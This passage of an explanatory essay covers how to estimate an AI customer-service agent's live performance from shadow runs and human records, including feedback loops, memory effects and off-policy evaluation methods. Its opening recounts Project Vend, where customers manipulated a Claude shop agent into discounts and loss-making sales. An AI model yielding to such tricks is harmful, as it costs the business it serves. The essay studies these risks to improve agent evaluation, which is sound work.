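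Customers found such weaknesses in Project Vend. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, managed stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

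Claudius lost money, and Anthropic says in a later account that mischievous employees goaded it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, describes a "legal influencer" trick that customers used to get discounts and free cubes. Claudius also priced badly when no one was tricking it, so its losses do not measure how much customers had learned.

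For a second phase in late 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave the shop newer Claude models, software for keeping track of customers, a better web browser and a second agent, "Seymour Cash", as chief executive. The Decoder reports that direct discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, though it calls the results mixed. MarketNews' *Project Vend*, a repost of material from Anthropic, states that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on. It also notes that the setup kept changing, so the phases had no clean boundary. The improvement therefore cannot be credited to any one fix. The drop in discounts also does not show that customers stopped looking for new tricks.

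Project Vend was a live trial, not a test of a shadow run. Its first customers worked for the company that had built the model, and some enjoyed fooling it. Ordinary shoppers may try less often, but they have more reason to persist when they could get a refund instead of a metal cube. The trial shows that customers can find and exploit such weaknesses, but not how often they would do so with another company's agent.

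A shadow run gives customers nothing to learn from, since the agent's concessions never reach them. Even an agent that copied every recorded refusal would be untested against the requests that customers invent once they know what they are dealing with. (Successful tricks may also attract additional claims, which is a change in demand.)

### Hints in human-handled records

Some customers treat human workers as if they were machines, asking whether they are talking to a bot or complaining about a scripted answer. If these customers abandon more claims than others, an agent may face the same problem, although they may simply have been angrier from the start. Many companies also place a simple chatbot in front of their workers, as Taobao did, and can see from its logs which customers try to get past it. Those customers might still accept a more capable agent.

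Reviewers can also mark the steps where the outcome depends on a customer's effort, honesty or promise. Sending a photo takes effort, whereas an order lookup needs nothing from the customer. Choi and colleagues found that, among small debts AI callers kept for the long term, the lasting shortfall was largest for borrowers with low credit scores. They suggest that borrowers with high scores mainly need a reminder, while the others need persuading.

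An earlier service failure is another sign that customers may behave differently toward a live agent. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* discusses a randomised experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas on AI in online chats. Wang, Zhu and colleagues summarise its result as faster replies and better customer sentiment in some chats, but poor performance when the company had to make up for an earlier failure. Human-handled records often show whether a customer has written before.

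Repeat contacts can also show whether customers rely on what workers tell them and learn from earlier chats. On Taobao, 43 percent of chats led to another contact about the same problem within a week. A message such as "your colleague told me I could keep it" shows that the customer acted on a worker's statement. If refused customers return with a new story and get a different answer from another worker, they are already probing for weaknesses, and an agent that treats every chat as new would be easier to exploit.

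These signs help a company decide where to look, but they don't show the size of the effect and can suggest the wrong direction. Jabarian and Henkel asked the recruitment company's own recruiters to predict the results of the interview experiment. The job offer rate and retention both rose with the AI, but only 15 percent of the recruiters had expected a higher offer rate and only 13 percent had expected higher retention.

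## Feedback loops between the agent, its workplace and later cases

An agent's action in one case can change later cases, including those of customers who have never dealt with the agent. Sending a replacement leaves one fewer item in stock, and escalating a case makes the next customer wait longer for a human. In a shadow run, the agent always works with the stock, queues and caseload that the workers produce. Once it is live, its own actions affect these conditions too, in addition to any change in how individual customers react.

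### Shared stock and busy staff

At step four of the parcel claim, the agent checks whether the item is in stock. Suppose the warehouse has 20 left. In one week the workers send 15 replacements, but the agent would have sent 30. The stock never falls below five during the shadow run, so all 30 of the agent's proposals pass the check. If the agent were live, the item would run out after 20 replacements, and the last ten customers would have to wait or accept a refund. A reviewer who read the proposals one by one would find nothing wrong. Adding them up would reveal the shortage, but not what the agent would do once the item was out of stock.

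Escalations use up staff time in the same way. Suppose a team can finish ten escalated cases an hour, and the shadow run predicts that the agent would escalate eight an hour. In the simplest standard model of a queue, with random arrival and handling times, a case then takes 1/(10 − 8) hours on average, or 30 minutes including the wait. If some waiting customers write again and raise arrivals to 9.5 an hour, the average rises to two hours, and more customers write again. The shadow run can predict the original eight escalations an hour but not the repeat messages, because no customers wait on the agent's escalations during a shadow run.

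Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged its staff's workload, though no shadow run was involved. According to International Business Times Australia's *Commonwealth Bank Axes 119 More Jobs in Fresh Round of Cuts* (2026), the bank planned to cut 45 call-centre jobs because of an AI voice bot, but reversed the decision after protests and evidence that call volumes had not fallen as expected. The article does not suggest that the bot caused the calls. Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* adds that by May 2026 the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee. A company cannot work out how many staff it needs from that share alone, because the number of conversations may change too.

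### The same error in every case

Workers tend to make different mistakes, and one worker's misunderstanding affects only that worker's cases. An agent uses the same model and instructions for every case, so one misreading can affect every case of a certain kind on the same day.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 claims a week and gets 2 percent of them wrong on average. If the errors are independent, there are usually between 11 and 29 a week. But if the agent errs only when a courier rewords its tracking page, the errors arrive together. Say this happens in one week out of ten, and the agent then misreads all 200 claims involving that courier. The average error rate is still 2 percent, but the company has nine weeks without errors and one with 200.

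If such weeks occur independently, a four-week shadow run has a 66 percent chance of containing none and reporting no errors at all. More claims per week would not help, but more weeks would. In general, if the errors in any two claims have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of errors in *n* claims with error rate *p* is

$$np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

With a correlation of only 0.05, 1,000 claims reveal about as much about the error rate as 20 independent ones.

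Workers can share errors too, for instance if they all follow the same faulty manual. If a bad week does fall within the shadow run, the record will contain all 200 mistakes, but not what happens when 200 customers receive the wrong decision at once and contact the same support team.

### Notes the agent writes and later reads

Some agents store their past cases and look up similar ones before acting, so an error in one case can spread to later ones. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three such agents and found that they tended to copy what they retrieved. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output.

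One agent answered clinicians' questions about health records, and another planned paths for a car. Each began with a small memory of past cases and then followed one of four rules for adding new ones:

| What the agent added to its memory | Health-record questions answered correctly | Driving plans that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% |
| Every case it handled | 13.0% | 32.5% |
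| Cases a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% |
| Cases that matched the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% |

Both agents did worse when they stored every case than when they stored none, and much better when they stored only correct ones. The language model's approval was enough for the health-record agent but not for the driving agent. A company that fills the agent's memory with the workers' cases during a shadow run may therefore get results that don't last. Once the agent is live, its own cases enter the memory, and its performance depends on how well someone checks them.

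Deleting a bad note may not stop an agent from repeating the error. Suppose the parcel agent refunds a customer at step two, receives no complaint and notes that it should refund missing parcels at once. It follows this note in the next 50 claims before an engineer deletes it. The records of those 50 early refunds remain, and the agent may infer the same rule from them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this "error reproduction" in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026).

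The paper compared agents that stored guidance derived from past tasks with agents that used it once and discarded it. After ten rounds, the agents that discarded guidance had a higher success rate in all four comparisons. On simulated household tasks, they succeeded 54.7 percent of the time with one model and 96.0 percent with another, compared with 26.7 and 92.7 percent for the agents that stored it. The evidence that old errors caused new ones is weaker, because it consists of associations between earlier and later rules. The paper does not claim that agents with memory inevitably get worse.

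### Performative prediction

A company can also retrain the model itself on the results of the model's decisions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of models that change the data on which they are judged. In one example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that arise when that model is deployed. The loss ℓ measures the model's error on a data point z. The model's "performative risk" is its average loss on the data it brings about:

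$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

A shadow run measures the loss on data produced while the workers are in charge. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues do not consider the period before any model is deployed. Their framework therefore covers changes from one deployed model to the next, but not the effect of the first deployment, which is the step from shadow to live.

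A model is at a stable point if retraining it on the data it has brought about gives back the same model:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if εβ/γ is less than 1. ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount, and the smoothness β limits how much that shift can change the gradient used in training. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum, and a larger γ keeps the retrained model from moving as far. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

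A stable model is not necessarily the best one. The paper illustrates this with a biased coin, and the same point can be shown with invented numbers. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, and that chance rises by two points for every ten points the model's prediction is above 50 percent. A model trained on shadow data predicts 70 percent, but once it is live the event happens 74 percent of the time. Retraining raises the prediction until it settles at 75 percent, where prediction and outcome agree. A prediction of 83 percent would have a lower average squared error because, although the event would happen only 77 percent of the time, it would be easier to predict.

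Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model is close to the best one if the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss is well behaved. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that in other cases a stable model can be far from the best.

### An invented example with 1,000 claims a week

A feedback loop can arise even if nobody retrains the agent. Suppose, in an invented example, that a company receives 1,000 claims a week and its workers approve 60 percent of them. The agent would approve 70 percent, so the shadow run forecasts 700 approvals a week. But news of easy approvals spreads, and each approval above the usual 600 brings *k* further claims the next week. If A is the number of approvals in week *t*, then

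$$A_{t+1}=0.7\,\left[\,1000+k\,(A_t-600)\,\right]$$

If the loop settles, the number of approvals no longer changes from week to week, and solving for it gives

$$A=600+\frac{100}{1-0.7k}$$

| Further claims per extra approval (*k*) | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 12 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (shadow forecast) | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| 0.3 | 700 | 721 | 726 | 727 | 727 |
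| 1.0 | 700 | 770 | 853 | 929 | 933 |
| 1.6 | 700 | 812 | 1,078 | 3,013 | Grows without limit |

When *k* is above the threshold of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, each extra approval leads to more than one further approval the next week. A real company has a limited number of customers, so *k* would eventually have to fall, but the company could run out of money first.

The agent approves 70 percent of claims in every row, as the shadow run predicted, and only the number of claims differs. At *k* = 1.0, that number settles at 1,333 a week, and the company pays a third more claims than it had budgeted for. The example assumes the additional claims are as good as the original ones. If easy approvals attract weaker claims and the agent detects them, its approval rate will fall and dampen the loop. If it doesn't detect them, a growing share of its approvals will be mistakes.

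### A robot that retrained on its own results

*Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) compares replay with a test in which the effects of a system's actions accumulate over several weeks. It studies household robots that learn a person's routine by watching and then move objects in advance, for example by putting out a cereal bowl before breakfast. Earlier studies had tested two such methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, only by replaying a recorded routine.

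In the new test, the robot's actions took effect in three simulated households. A scripted user followed the recorded routine, skipped any task the robot had already done and fetched objects from wherever the robot had left them. An adapting user, played by the language model gpt-4o-mini, could also respond to the robot's moves by leaving an object where the robot had put it, moving it back or taking it to where it would be needed next. The robots only watched for the first five days. They retrained every five days on all past data, which increasingly included their own actions and the user's corrections.

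The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the robot makes unhelpful moves or misses helpful ones. Net work saved is the number of moves the robot spared the user minus the number the user made to undo the robot's actions. The table gives it as a percentage of the moves the user would have made alone.

| Method | F1 offline | F1, scripted user | F1, adapting user | Net work saved, scripted user | Net work saved, adapting user |
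|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.264 | 0.216 | 16.6% | 2.1% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.296 | 0.002 | 20.3% | −159.9% |
| GAP | – | 0.452 | 0.388 | 30.8% | 17.7% |
| Robot that knows the user's next moves | – | 0.651 | 0.617 | 51.3% | 44.4% |

With STREAK, the adapting user made about 260 moves for every 100 she would have made without a robot. The result might have been worse if Patel and Chernova had not limited STREAK to two actions per time step to keep it under control. STREAK saved the scripted user some work, but in 48.3 percent of her original moves she had to fetch an object from where the robot had wrongly put it.

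The drop in F1 probably overstates the effect of feedback, because the test with the scripted user was also harder. Even a robot that knew the user's next moves scored only 0.651 on it, less than STREAK's offline score, because it could not get ahead of several moves made in quick succession. The net work added by STREAK does not depend on this comparison.

SLaTe-PRO's score was low mainly for reasons other than retraining. In a further test with the scripted user, the robots watched without acting until the last five days, so their training data contained none of their own actions. SLaTe-PRO's F1 was still only 0.345, far below 0.634, and it saved 24.2 percent of the work. When the robots acted and retrained throughout, it saved 16.6 percent. STREAK improved after training on its own results, saving 20.3 percent of the work instead of 0.4 percent. Patel and Chernova attribute this improvement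 to STREAK's design, which is meant to adapt to changing data.

They also tried leaving the actions that the user had rejected out of the training data. This reduced the net work saved by 14.3 percentage points, even though keeping only correct cases had helped the agents with memories. One possible reason for the difference is that a robot's mistakes change the home it has to keep working in, so a robot trained without those mistakes learns about a tidier home than the real one.

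GAP, Patel and Chernova's own method, infers what the user is trying to do and learns which of its actions they tend to undo. It saved work with both users, so this kind of feedback does not always ruin a system.

The study covers only three simulated households, and a language model may correct a robot more or less often than a person would. A person might also switch off a robot that doubled her work. The study counted every move as the same amount of work and kept the users' goals fixed. In a real home, someone whose robot makes the toast might use the time to cook an omelette, which would create new work for the robot to predict. The results show that a system can score well offline and still be harmful, but not how large the effect would be in customer service.

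### Loops that dampen themselves and tests that end too soon

In the claims example, the remaining distance to the final level changes by a factor of 0.7*k* each week, so the loop settles if 0.7*k* is between −1 and 1. This factor is negative if extra approvals reduce later claims, perhaps because satisfied customers don't write again. If each extra approval prevents 0.5 claims the next week, approvals settle at 674, so the shadow forecast of 700 is too high.

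Limited capacity often has the same dampening effect. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) gives the example of traffic predictions, which can become wrong when drivers jam the recommended route. An agent that sends every customer to the same pick-up point could likewise create the queue it was trying to avoid. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) notes that such balancing loops are not always stable. In an extreme example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the model's prediction is at least 0.5 and 1 if it is lower, so retraining alternates between predictions of 1 and 0 forever.

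Data that the model does not influence can also limit a feedback loop. Hardt proves that if part of the outcome is independent of the model, retraining with a sufficiently strong penalty on large predictions converges to a scaled version of that part, even if the model's own influence is much stronger. The proof assumes a simple, mostly linear form of feedback. The result gives a company reason to look for evidence the agent cannot influence, such as the courier's own delivery photos.

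Even a live test can miss a slow feedback loop. At *k* = 1.0, a four-week trial would end with 853 approvals a week, about two thirds of the way from the shadow forecast to the eventual level of 933. If news of easy approvals took three months to spread instead of a week, the trial would end with 700 approvals a week and seem to confirm the forecast.

Hardt shows that, if conditions stay constant, three successive rounds are enough to calculate where such a loop will settle. At *k* = 1.0, approvals in the first three weeks are 700, 770 and 819. The second increase is 49/70, or 0.7, of the first, so the final level is 700 + 70/(1 − 0.7), or about 933. But chance alone could easily move a weekly total by 28, which would make a ratio based on three weeks almost useless. Claims may also rise because of Christmas or a courier strike. Lee and Zrnic (2026) study this mixture of outside changes and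 changes the model causes in *Partially Performative Prediction*. A shadow run cannot supply any of the three rounds, because the agent has not yet approved anything.

A trial can also be too small to reveal the loop. If the agent handles a random tenth of the claims and *k* is 1.0, total approvals settle only about 26 above the usual 600, which is roughly the size of the random weekly variation. Comparing the two groups doesn't reveal the loop either, because the additional claims go to both, and the approval rates stay at 60 percent for the workers and 70 percent for the agent. To detect the loop, the company would have to randomise whole groups of customers or periods of time instead of single claims.

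## Estimating live performance by reweighting human records

Detecting a slow feedback loop requires a live trial, which exposes customers to the agent's mistakes. A company with thousands of human-handled cases might hope to estimate the agent's success rate from them first, which is an off-policy evaluation problem.

The simplest methods give more weight to cases in which the worker did what the agent would probably have done. They work only if workers handle similar cases differently. For the parcel claim, the records would need to include some workers who gave a refund at step two and others who asked for a photo.

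### Where the weights come from

Let *b*(*a*|*s*) be the probability that the worker takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *e*(*a*|*s*) the probability that the agent does. A situation is again everything that has happened in the case so far. Under the worker's policy, a trajectory τ of *T* steps has probability

$$\Pr\nolimits_b(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} b(a_t\mid s_t)\;p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

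The *p* terms cover everything outside the worker's control, such as which claims arrive, how customers reply and what the payment system returns. Nobody knows these probabilities. But the agent's formula contains the same *p* terms, with *e* in place of *b*, so they cancel when the analyst divides one formula by the other:

$$w(\tau)=\frac{\Pr_e(\tau)}{\Pr_b(\tau)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{e(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

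This ratio is the importance weight. If *R* is 1 for a case that ends well and 0 otherwise, the average of *wR* over the worker's cases estimates the agent's success rate:

$$\mathbb{E}_b[wR]=\sum_\tau \Pr\nolimits_b(\tau)\,\frac{\Pr_e(\tau)}{\Pr_b(\tau)}\,R(\tau)=\sum_\tau \Pr\nolimits_e(\tau)\,R(\tau)=J_{\text{agent}}$$

Statisticians call this importance sampling. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) compares several ways of applying it to sequences of decisions. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) derives the same ratio for language-model agents.

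The *p* terms cancel only if they are the same for worker and agent. If customers hang up because the agent is a program, or the agent's earlier refunds have attracted new claims, the terms differ and the weights do not correct for the difference.

Suppose workers refund 100 of 1,000 claims at step two and ask for a photo in the other 900. Seventy of the refunded claims end well, as do 810 of the others. The agent would refund 80 percent of claims at that step and act like the workers at every other step. Each refunded case gets a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8, and each photo case gets a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The agent's estimated success rate is (8 × 70 + 0.22 × 810)/1,000, or about 74 percent, compared with the workers' 88 percent.

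This calculation needs overlap, meaning that workers sometimes take each action the agent might take in the same situation. If no worker had ever refunded early, all 1,000 cases would have a weight of 0.2. With 90 percent of them ending well, the estimate would be 18 percent. The problem would be visible in the weights, which should average about 1 but here average 0.2.

If an agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, any case where it diverges from the worker has a weight of zero. Only the fully matched cases count, and these are the same cases that supplied the bounds on live success. The bounds assume nothing about the outcomes of the other cases, whereas reweighting uses the matched cases to estimate them. This is valid only if the worker's choice in a recorded situation was unrelated to how the case would otherwise have turned out.

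### Dividing by the total weight

The basic estimate can exceed 100 percent when a few successful cases have very large weights. Weighted importance sampling prevents this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases:

$$\hat J_{\text{weighted}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_iR_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

A very large weight now appears in both the numerator and the denominator, which dampens its effect. Precup and colleagues note that this version is often more stable in practice. It is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the number of cases grows. With only one case, the weight cancels and the estimate is the outcome the worker achieved.

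The weighted estimate always lies between 0 and 100 percent, so it can look plausible even when it is badly wrong. If the record contained no early refunds, the estimate would be 90 percent, the success rate of the photo cases, although the agent's true rate in the example is 74 percent.

### How quickly long cases lose their value

Suppose that workers choose between two actions with equal probability at every step, while the agent chooses the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. The ratio at each step is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 or 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. These average 1, as they should, but their mean square is

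$$0.5\times1.8^2+0.5\times0.2^2=1.64$$

Over *T* steps, the mean squared weight is 1.64 to the power *T*. The effective sample size is the number of live cases that would give an equally precise estimate. For the weighted estimate, if outcomes are unrelated to the weights, it is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_b[w^2]}$$

| Steps per case | Mean squared weight | What 10,000 recorded cases are worth |
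|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 6,098 live cases |
| 5 | 11.9 | 843 |
| 10 | 141 | 71 |
| 20 | 19,810 | 0.5 |

A live agent would take the first action at all ten steps in 35 percent of ten-step cases. Among 10,000 human-handled cases, only about ten follow that path, so each has a weight of 357. About 98 more differ from it at one step. Together, these roughly 108 cases account for 74 percent of the total weight.

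With twenty steps, the agent takes the first action at every step in 12 percent of cases, but workers do so in only one case in a million. A record of 10,000 human cases will almost certainly contain no such case. To match the precision of 1,000 live cases, a company would need about 20 million recorded cases.

The loss depends on how much the two policies differ. If the agent chose the first action 60 percent of the time instead of 90, the mean square would be only 1.04 per step, and 10,000 twenty-step cases would be worth about 4,560 live ones. Reweighting therefore suits a modest change to an existing procedure far better than a new way of handling claims.

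### Weights that cover fewer actions

Some scores accumulate during a case, such as the number of minutes staff spend on it. The time spent at step three cannot depend on what happens at step eight, so there is no reason to weight it by the action at step eight. Per-decision importance sampling, which Precup and colleagues introduced, weights the score *r* at each step only by the actions up to that step:

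$$\hat J_{\text{per-decision}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{i,t}\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{e(a_{i,k}\mid s_{i,k})}{b(a_{i,k}\mid s_{i,k})}$$

In the two-action example, the mean squared weight on a score at step three is 4.4, compared with 141 for the whole ten-step case. The method doesn't help if a case is scored only at the end, because the final score depends on every action. Scores late in long cases also still have very large weights.

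Reweighting can give worse estimates than always guessing zero. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) describes an experiment in a small grid world that used recorded movements to estimate the score of a program that heads for a goal, when the recorded policy had rarely gone near the goal. The true score was 3.0, so always guessing zero would have given a mean squared error of 9.1. Per-decision estimates had an error of 9.7 with 100 recorded runs, 1,661 with 200 and 294 with 500. Errors were larger with 200 and 500 runs probably because a few of those samples happened to include a run with a huge weight.

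Marginalized weights avoid multiplying over the whole case. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, compare how often the two policies reach a situation, by whatever route. If *d* is a policy's state distribution, its average score per step is

$$\bar r_{\text{agent}}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim b}\left[\frac{d_e(s)}{d_b(s)}\cdot\frac{e(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}\cdot r(s,a)\right]$$

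They illustrate the benefit with positions arranged in a circle. One policy usually moves clockwise, and the other moves counterclockwise just as often. In the long run, each policy visits all positions equally often, so the first ratio is 1 and the weight is a single action ratio. If each policy moves in its preferred direction 90 percent of the time, the mean squared weight is 8.1 for a process of any length. The product of the action ratios over ten steps would have a mean square of more than a billion.

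The analyst has to estimate the ratio of the two state distributions. Liu, Tang and colleagues do this with a balance condition. If the weights are right, the weighted flow of recorded moves into each situation must match the weight of that situation. Their method searches for weights that keep the worst imbalance small. It requires the recorded policy to reach every relevant situation, so it cannot make up for missing overlap.

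The gain also disappears if a situation includes the full conversation. Only one sequence of messages leads to each transcript, so the ratio of the two state distributions is again the product of all the earlier action ratios. Marginalized weights help only after someone summarises transcripts into situations that cases can reach by different routes, such as "photo received, item in stock, nothing sent yet".

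### Predicting outcomes instead of weighting them

Fitted Q evaluation trains a model to predict how a case will end if the agent takes a certain action and then finishes the case itself. (In the performance difference lemma, the worker took over after the action.) The analyst starts at the last step and works backwards:

$$\hat Q_t=\arg\min_f\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[r_{i,t}+\hat V_{t+1}(s_{i,t+1})-f(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\right]^2,\qquad \hat V_t(s)=\sum_a e(a\mid s)\,\hat Q_t(s,a)$$

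After the last step, V̂ is zero. The average of V̂ over the opening situations is the estimated live success rate. The method doesn't use the worker's action probabilities or multiply any weights, so its estimates vary much less from sample to sample.

Its weakness is bias. In the parcel example, a model trained on few early refunds might predict 90 percent for both early refunds and photo requests. The estimate for the agent would then be 90 percent instead of 74. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this kind of bias is generally hard to measure from the data. An error in the model for step eight also enters the training targets for step seven and, through them, the models for all the earlier steps.

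Doubly robust estimation uses the model's predictions and corrects them with weighted prediction errors. Jiang and Li extended it from single decisions to sequences. With ρ for the action ratio *e*/*b* at one step, their estimate for a case is D₁, which the analyst calculates backwards from the end:

$$D_t=\hat V_t(s_t)+\rho_t\left[r_t+D_{t+1}-\hat Q_t(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

In the parcel example, the model predicts that 90 percent of early refunds end well, but only 70 percent of the recorded ones do. The error averages −0.20 over 100 cases, each with a weight of 8, so the correction over 1,000 claims is −0.16. The photo cases need no correction. The estimate is 0.90 − 0.16 = 0.74, which is correct even though the model is wrong. If the record contained no early refunds, the model's error would go uncorrected.

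If the action probabilities are known and the analyst fits the model on separate cases, the estimate is unbiased however poor the model is. If the probabilities must also be estimated, the estimate approaches the truth as the data grow when either the probabilities or the model is right, which is why the method is called "doubly robust". With human records, the probabilities and the model can easily both be wrong. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) applies the same idea to marginalized weights.

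Jiang and Li tested their method on three problems. In Mountain Car, a simulated driving task with 100 steps, it beat both ordinary and weighted importance sampling in all four comparisons. In a sailing game, weighted importance sampling matched it in two of four. The third problem, based on a charity's emails to potential donors, has 22 steps and 12 possible actions, and most resembles customer service. There, a variant that also relied on a model of donors' responses was the most accurate in every comparison. But the records and the right answers came from a simulator, and the variant modelled donors' responses the same way the simulator did. The policy that produced the records also chose actions at random with known probabilities, which no human workforce does.

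Jiang and Li also prove a limit that matters for conversations. If every transcript counts as a separate situation and the analyst assumes nothing about which transcripts are alike, the variance of any unbiased estimate per case is at least

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T+1}\mathbb{E}_b\left[\rho_{1:t-1}^2\,\mathrm{Var}_t\big(V(s_t)\big)\right]$$

Here ρ₁:ₜ₋₁ is the product of the action ratios before step *t*, and Var measures how much the customer's next reply changes the chance of success. A doubly robust estimate with a perfect model reaches this limit. Suppose that in the two-action example, each case still has a 90 percent chance of ending well after the last action. With 10,000 recorded cases, the standard error is then at least 3.6 percentage points for ten-step cases and 42 points for twenty-step cases. With 10,000 live cases, it would be 0.3 points. A more precise estimate needs assumptions about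 which cases are alike, and can be biased if those assumptions are wrong.

### What human records lack

Importance weights divide by the worker's action probabilities, which are not recorded. Precup and colleagues acknowledge that the policy that produced the data may be unknown, may depend on more than the current situation, or may not exist as probabilities. Their alternative, tree backup, uses only the agent's probabilities. At each step, it combines the recorded continuation for the action the worker took with estimated values for the actions the worker did not take. It still needs overlap, meaning that every combination of situation and action must keep recurring in the data.

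An analyst can also estimate the worker's probabilities by training a model to predict what workers do, but small errors multiply across steps. If the estimated probability of each recorded action is 10 percent too low, the weight is 2.9 times too high after ten steps and 8.2 times too high after twenty. Dividing by the total weight removes an error shared by all cases, but not one that affects some kinds of claim more than others. Records of AI systems can lack these probabilities too. Liu, Xiong and colleagues treat the recorded policy as unknown because logs may mix different models, prompts and versions.

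Overlap is almost impossible with free text. A worker and an agent may both ask for a photo, but they will hardly ever use the same fifty words. An analyst could calculate the probability of the worker's exact words under each policy, but even if the mean squared ratio of those probabilities is only 1.1 per word, it compounds to 117 over a fifty-word message. Li, Bi and Ding stress that when the recorded policy never takes an action the other policy would take, more records of the same kind do not fill the gap.

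Workers also act on cues that never enter the record. Suppose half of all customers phone before they write, and these calls, which nobody logs, make it clear that the courier lost the parcel. Workers refund 80 percent of these clear claims at step two, but only 20 percent of the others. A refund at that step ends well in 95 percent of the clear claims and 55 percent of the others.

Half of all claims are clear, and refunds succeed for 95 percent of those and 55 percent of the rest, so an agent that refunds everyone would succeed on 75 percent of claims. But 80 percent of the recorded refunds went to clear claims, so 87 percent of them succeeded. From the record, workers appear to refund half of all claims at random, so each refunded case gets a weight of 2, and the estimate for the agent is 87 percent. This is 12 points too high because the workers picked good candidates for a refund using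 information that neither the analyst nor the agent has.

This is hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded cue influences both the action and the outcome. A larger record would make the estimate of 87 percent more precise without correcting it. Confounding can also make early refunds look worse than they are, if workers use them mainly to placate customers who are already furious. None of the estimators above solves this problem, because they all compare cases that look alike in the record. The bounds from fully matched cases avoid it, but they are much wider.

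### Grouping messages into action types

Analysts usually address missing overlap by grouping actions into a few types, such as asking for evidence, refunding, replacing, refusing and escalating, instead of matching exact wording. Requests for a photo then count as the same action however they are worded. This lets the analyst estimate how often workers choose each type, and makes the agent's choices much more likely to appear in the record.

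Grouping messages by type assumes that the agent's messages work as well as the workers' messages of the same type. "Could you send us a photo of your doorstep?" and "We cannot process your claim without photographic evidence" are both requests for evidence, but the second may lose more customers. If 90 percent of cases end well after the workers' requests and 80 percent after the agent's, the estimate for those cases is 10 percentage points too high.

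Situations also need grouping, which can hide a recorded cue. For example, a transcript may show that the customer is angry. If workers refund angry customers more often and the analyst's summary of the situation leaves out anger, the estimate is confounded even though the information was available. A good summary keeps everything that influences both the worker's choice and the outcome.

Li, Bi and Ding describe the trade-off mathematically for their method, which groups situations into cells. One term in their error bound reflects how much average scores within a cell differ between policies, and this term doesn't shrink with more data. Smaller cells reduce it but leave fewer cases per cell. Their proof requires the analyst to fix the grouping in advance or derive it from separate data, so the bound doesn't cover a company that adjusts its action types until the estimate looks reasonable.

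### What a shadow run adds to the records

A stepwise shadow run can be used to estimate the agent's probability in each ratio. The software can request many proposals from the agent in the same situation and count how often the agent chooses each action type. If 80 out of 100 proposals are refunds, *e* is about 0.8, plus or minus 0.08. The same counts provide the agent's probabilities for fitted Q evaluation.

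Reweighting makes proposals after the first divergence useful. If the agent would ask for a photo 20 percent of the time at step two, it would sometimes reach the point where the worker receives the photo, so its choices there count towards the estimate. The agent's probabilities may still be slightly off, because the recorded history does not include its own reasoning.

A shadow run can also show where overlap is missing, because a reviewer can list the situations in which the agent often proposes an action that workers never took there. If these proposals make up 2 percent of steps, assuming the worst and then the best results for them may still give a useful range for live performance. The records contain little evidence about the agent if the share is 30 percent.

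A shadow run supplies *e* in the formulas, but it supplies no customer reply or score for an action that nobody took. Most of what it supplies doesn't require current cases, because a company that stored the agent's inputs can collect the same proposals from old records.

### Choosing which extra cases to run live

One solution is to add a few cases in which new actions take effect, and choose them so that they fill the gaps in the record. Li, Bi and Ding call these cases "probes" and propose a method, CAD, for choosing them. Let *d* be the share of the agent's live steps that involve a certain action in a certain situation, and *q* the share of such steps in the records and probes combined. CAD tries to minimise

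$$\Psi(q)=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)}$$

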